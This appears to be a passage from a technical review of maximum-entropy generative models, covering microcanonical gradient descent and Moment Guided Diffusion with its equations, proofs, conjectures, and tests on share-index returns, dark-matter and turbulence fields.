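Fitting $\theta_*$ by maximum likelihood requires repeated sampling, which is slow when the energy has separate deep valleys. Bruna and Mallat (2018), in *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models*, avoided this sampling by starting from noise and moving each sample by gradient descent until its statistics matched those of one training example. Such methods are called microcanonical. *Scale Dependencies and Self-Similar Models with Wavelet Scattering Spectra* (2022) applies them to time series, and *Scattering transforms on the sphere, application to large scale structure modelling* (2024) applies them to a full-sky map of cosmic structure. But the resulting distribution generally does not have maximum entropy, as *Generative Models of Multi-channel Data from a Single Example* (2022) acknowledges.

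*Mean-Field Microcanonical Gradient Descent* (Häggbom, Karlsmark and Andén, 2024) measured this error on a series in which each value depends weakly on the one before. After 36 steps, the KL divergence from the true distribution began to rise because the samples kept losing variety. The generated series all ended up with nearly the same statistics, whereas the statistics of real series vary. Like the samples from Pan and Kern's copier, these samples varied too little, but they were not copies.

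Moving 128 series together and matching only their average reduced the lowest divergence from 2.76 to 0.09. Häggbom and colleagues' bound on the lost entropy contains a term proportional to $r/(Nd)$, where $r$ is the number of statistics on the list, $N$ is the number of series that move together, and $d$ is the length of each series. A longer list may therefore need a larger group of series.

### Moment Guided Diffusion

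Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues (2026), in *MGD*, also move many samples together, but along a path from noise to data. They call the method Moment Guided Diffusion. Time runs from pure noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$, the opposite of the convention used so far. The path is

$$I_t=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)Z+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)X,$$

where $Z$ is Gaussian noise and $X$ a random training example. An ordinary diffusion model would try to reproduce the whole distribution of $I_t$. Moment Guided Diffusion reproduces only the averages $m_t=\mathbb{E}[\phi(I_t)]$.

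The samples $X_t$ start as noise and follow

$$dX_t=(\eta_t-\sigma^2\theta_t)^{\mathsf T}\nabla\phi(X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,\sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $dW_t$ is fresh random noise and the volatility $\sigma$ sets its strength. The drift is a weighted sum of the gradients of the statistics, so no neural network is needed. Let $G_t$ be the $r\times r$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $\nabla\phi_i\cdot\nabla\phi_j$ over the samples, and let $b_t$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ over the samples. The averages of the statistics then change at the rate

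$$G_t\,\eta_t+\sigma^2\,(b_t-G_t\,\theta_t).$$

For this rate to equal $dm_t/dt$, it is enough to solve two systems of $r$ linear equations at each time:

$$G_t\,\eta_t=\frac{dm_t}{dt},\qquad G_t\,\theta_t=b_t.$$

The weights $\eta_t$ move the averages along the path, and $\theta_t$ cancels the change caused by the added noise. The second system is the one Guth and colleagues solve for score matching, except that its averages are taken over the generated samples instead of the training examples.

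In practice, each step first applies $\eta_t$ and adds noise. The program then measures how far the averages are from their required values and solves for a correction. This avoids computing the second derivatives $\Delta\phi$, which are problematic when the statistics contain absolute values.

If $x$ is a single number and $x^2$ the only statistic, with average $v_t$ on the path, the equation becomes

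$$dx=\left(\frac{\dot v_t}{2v_t}-\frac{\sigma^2}{v_t}\right)x\,dt+\sqrt2\,\sigma\,dW_t .$$

The first term stretches or shrinks the samples, and the second pulls them towards zero just enough to offset the noise. For the training points −1 and +1, $v_t$ is always 1, so the samples remain standard Gaussian.

The added noise raises the entropy, while the guidance $\eta_t$ may lower it. A larger $\sigma$ should therefore bring the result closer to maximum entropy. But the drift grows like $\sigma^2$, which requires shorter steps, so the amount of computation also grows like $\sigma^2$.

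### Separate peaks without log-concavity

Guth and colleagues needed log-concavity because of distant peaks. On the path from noise to data, samples can divide between the peaks early, while the noise still merges the peaks. Lempereur and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional density with two unequal peaks, using $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ as statistics. With a small $\sigma$, the generated peaks were too narrow but had the right proportions. At $\sigma^2=5$, the generated density almost matched the target. As the barrier between the peaks rose, the number of steps MALA needed grew exponentially, while the number Moment Guided Diffusion needed stayed about the same.

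The result depends on the list, which can describe the target exactly and still be too short to guide samples to it. With only $x^2$ and the target's log-density as statistics, the maximum-entropy distribution is still exactly the target. But for $\sigma^2$ up to 1, the proportions of the peaks were wrong by a factor of about ten. Keeping the errors small required $\sigma^2$ of at least 500 and about 100 times as many steps as before.

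The sampler uses the averages at every noise level along its path, which also weakens the argument that only $r$ numbers come from the data. For the single statistic $|x|$, a short calculation shows that these averages together determine the whole distribution of $|x|$ in the training set. If the method converges to maximum entropy as $\sigma$ grows, the intermediate averages stop having any influence and only the final $r$ matter, but at small $\sigma$ the argument does not rule out copying.

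### Proofs and conjectures

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If the equation has a solution, the samples have the averages $m_t$ at every time | proved |
| For products of two coordinates and a Gaussian start, the result has maximum entropy at every $\sigma$ | proved |
| If the averages stay fixed in time, the distribution approaches maximum entropy as $\sigma$ grows | proved for bounded, very smooth statistics, with an extra term that confines the samples |
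| On the path from noise to data, the KL divergence from $p_*$ is at most $C/\sigma^2$ | conjectured, with support from a formal expansion and numerical tests |

The third result does not cover the method as used. Because the averages are fixed, the process has no guided path from noise to data, so it resembles ordinary Langevin sampling and can be slow when the distribution has several peaks. The theorem also requires four continuous derivatives, but scattering statistics contain absolute values, which are not differentiable at zero.

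If the conjectured rate is exact, halving the error doubles the computation needed. The constant $C$ depends on the statistics, which is why the two lists for the same two-peaked density needed such different values of $\sigma$.

### Shares, turbulence and dark matter

Lempereur and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of data with scattering statistics:

| Data | Size of one example | Statistics | Data values per statistic |
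|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index, a single series | 6,060 daily returns | 217 | 28 |
| Slices of simulated dark matter | 128 × 128 pixels | 2,392 | 7 |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 128 × 128 pixels | 2,392 | 7 |

They moved 100 samples together, with $\sigma^2$ up to 5.5 and at most 3,300 steps. They give no separate count of training fields for the dark matter and turbulence. The maximum entropy for these data is unknown, so they tracked a lower bound on the entropy of the samples. The bound levelled off once $\sigma^2$ reached about 2.5, and the remaining gap to its value at 5.5 shrank like $1/\sigma^2$. This fits the conjecture but does not prove that the limit has maximum entropy.

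The list of statistics does not include the distribution of the share index's volatility over five-day windows, but at $\sigma^2=5.5$ the generated series still matched the real one on this measure. At small $\sigma$, the generated series had too many quiet periods and bursts that were too strong. For the dark-matter fields, a larger $\sigma$ also improved the histogram of the finest wavelet coefficients.

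They report no direct test for copies. A test on the fields would have to allow for sideways shifts, as with the flows of Whittaker and colleagues. For the share index, one could search for generated stretches that closely match a stretch of the real series, and estimate how many matches to expect by chance by comparing different years of the real series.

### Missing structure or copied examples

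The samples lack any structure that the statistics don't capture, and more data doesn't help because it only improves the estimates of the same statistics. Lempereur and colleagues demonstrate this with 64 × 64 portraits from CelebA. Because scattering statistics average over all positions, the samples have edges and smooth regions but no faces. The entropy bound still converged at a similar $\sigma$, which suggests that the sampler worked and the list of statistics was inadequate.

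By contrast, a flexible network trained on too few examples copies them before it has learned the target distribution. With more data, it has time to learn the target before it starts copying, as Bonnaire and colleagues found with faces from the same collection.

The two errors also require different checks. Comparing generated and real data on a statistic outside the list can reveal missing structure, but Pan and Kern's results show that it would not reveal copying.

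When the data are a single long series or a few dozen fields with translation symmetry, a fixed list of statistics is probably the safer choice. These statistics are useless for portraits. Between these cases, the choice depends on whether the list captures the quantity a scientist wants to measure. Lempereur and colleagues did not train a network on the same small datasets for comparison. They also did not test whether their samples give correct error bars on a physical parameter, which Pan and Kern did for hydrogen maps.

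In their perspective article on generative AI for turbulence, Biferale and Buzzicotti say the method's main contribution is that it avoids the repeated sampling required by classical maximum-entropy fitting. They also value the explicit list because it shows which information the model keeps from the training data. They consider this an advantage when data are limited, but caution that too few data can still bias the averages. They distinguish errors caused by an incomplete list from errors in sampling, and warn that an easily interpreted model can still miss important features of a flow.

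Researchers do not yet know which statistics are needed to generate turbulence. Biferale and Buzzicotti suggest that one possible list is structure functions, which are the average powers of velocity differences between two points or times. They ask whether low orders are enough or whether the bursts typical of turbulence require higher ones, and whether scattering statistics would be more compact. The test on two-dimensional turbulence cannot settle these questions for three-dimensional flows.
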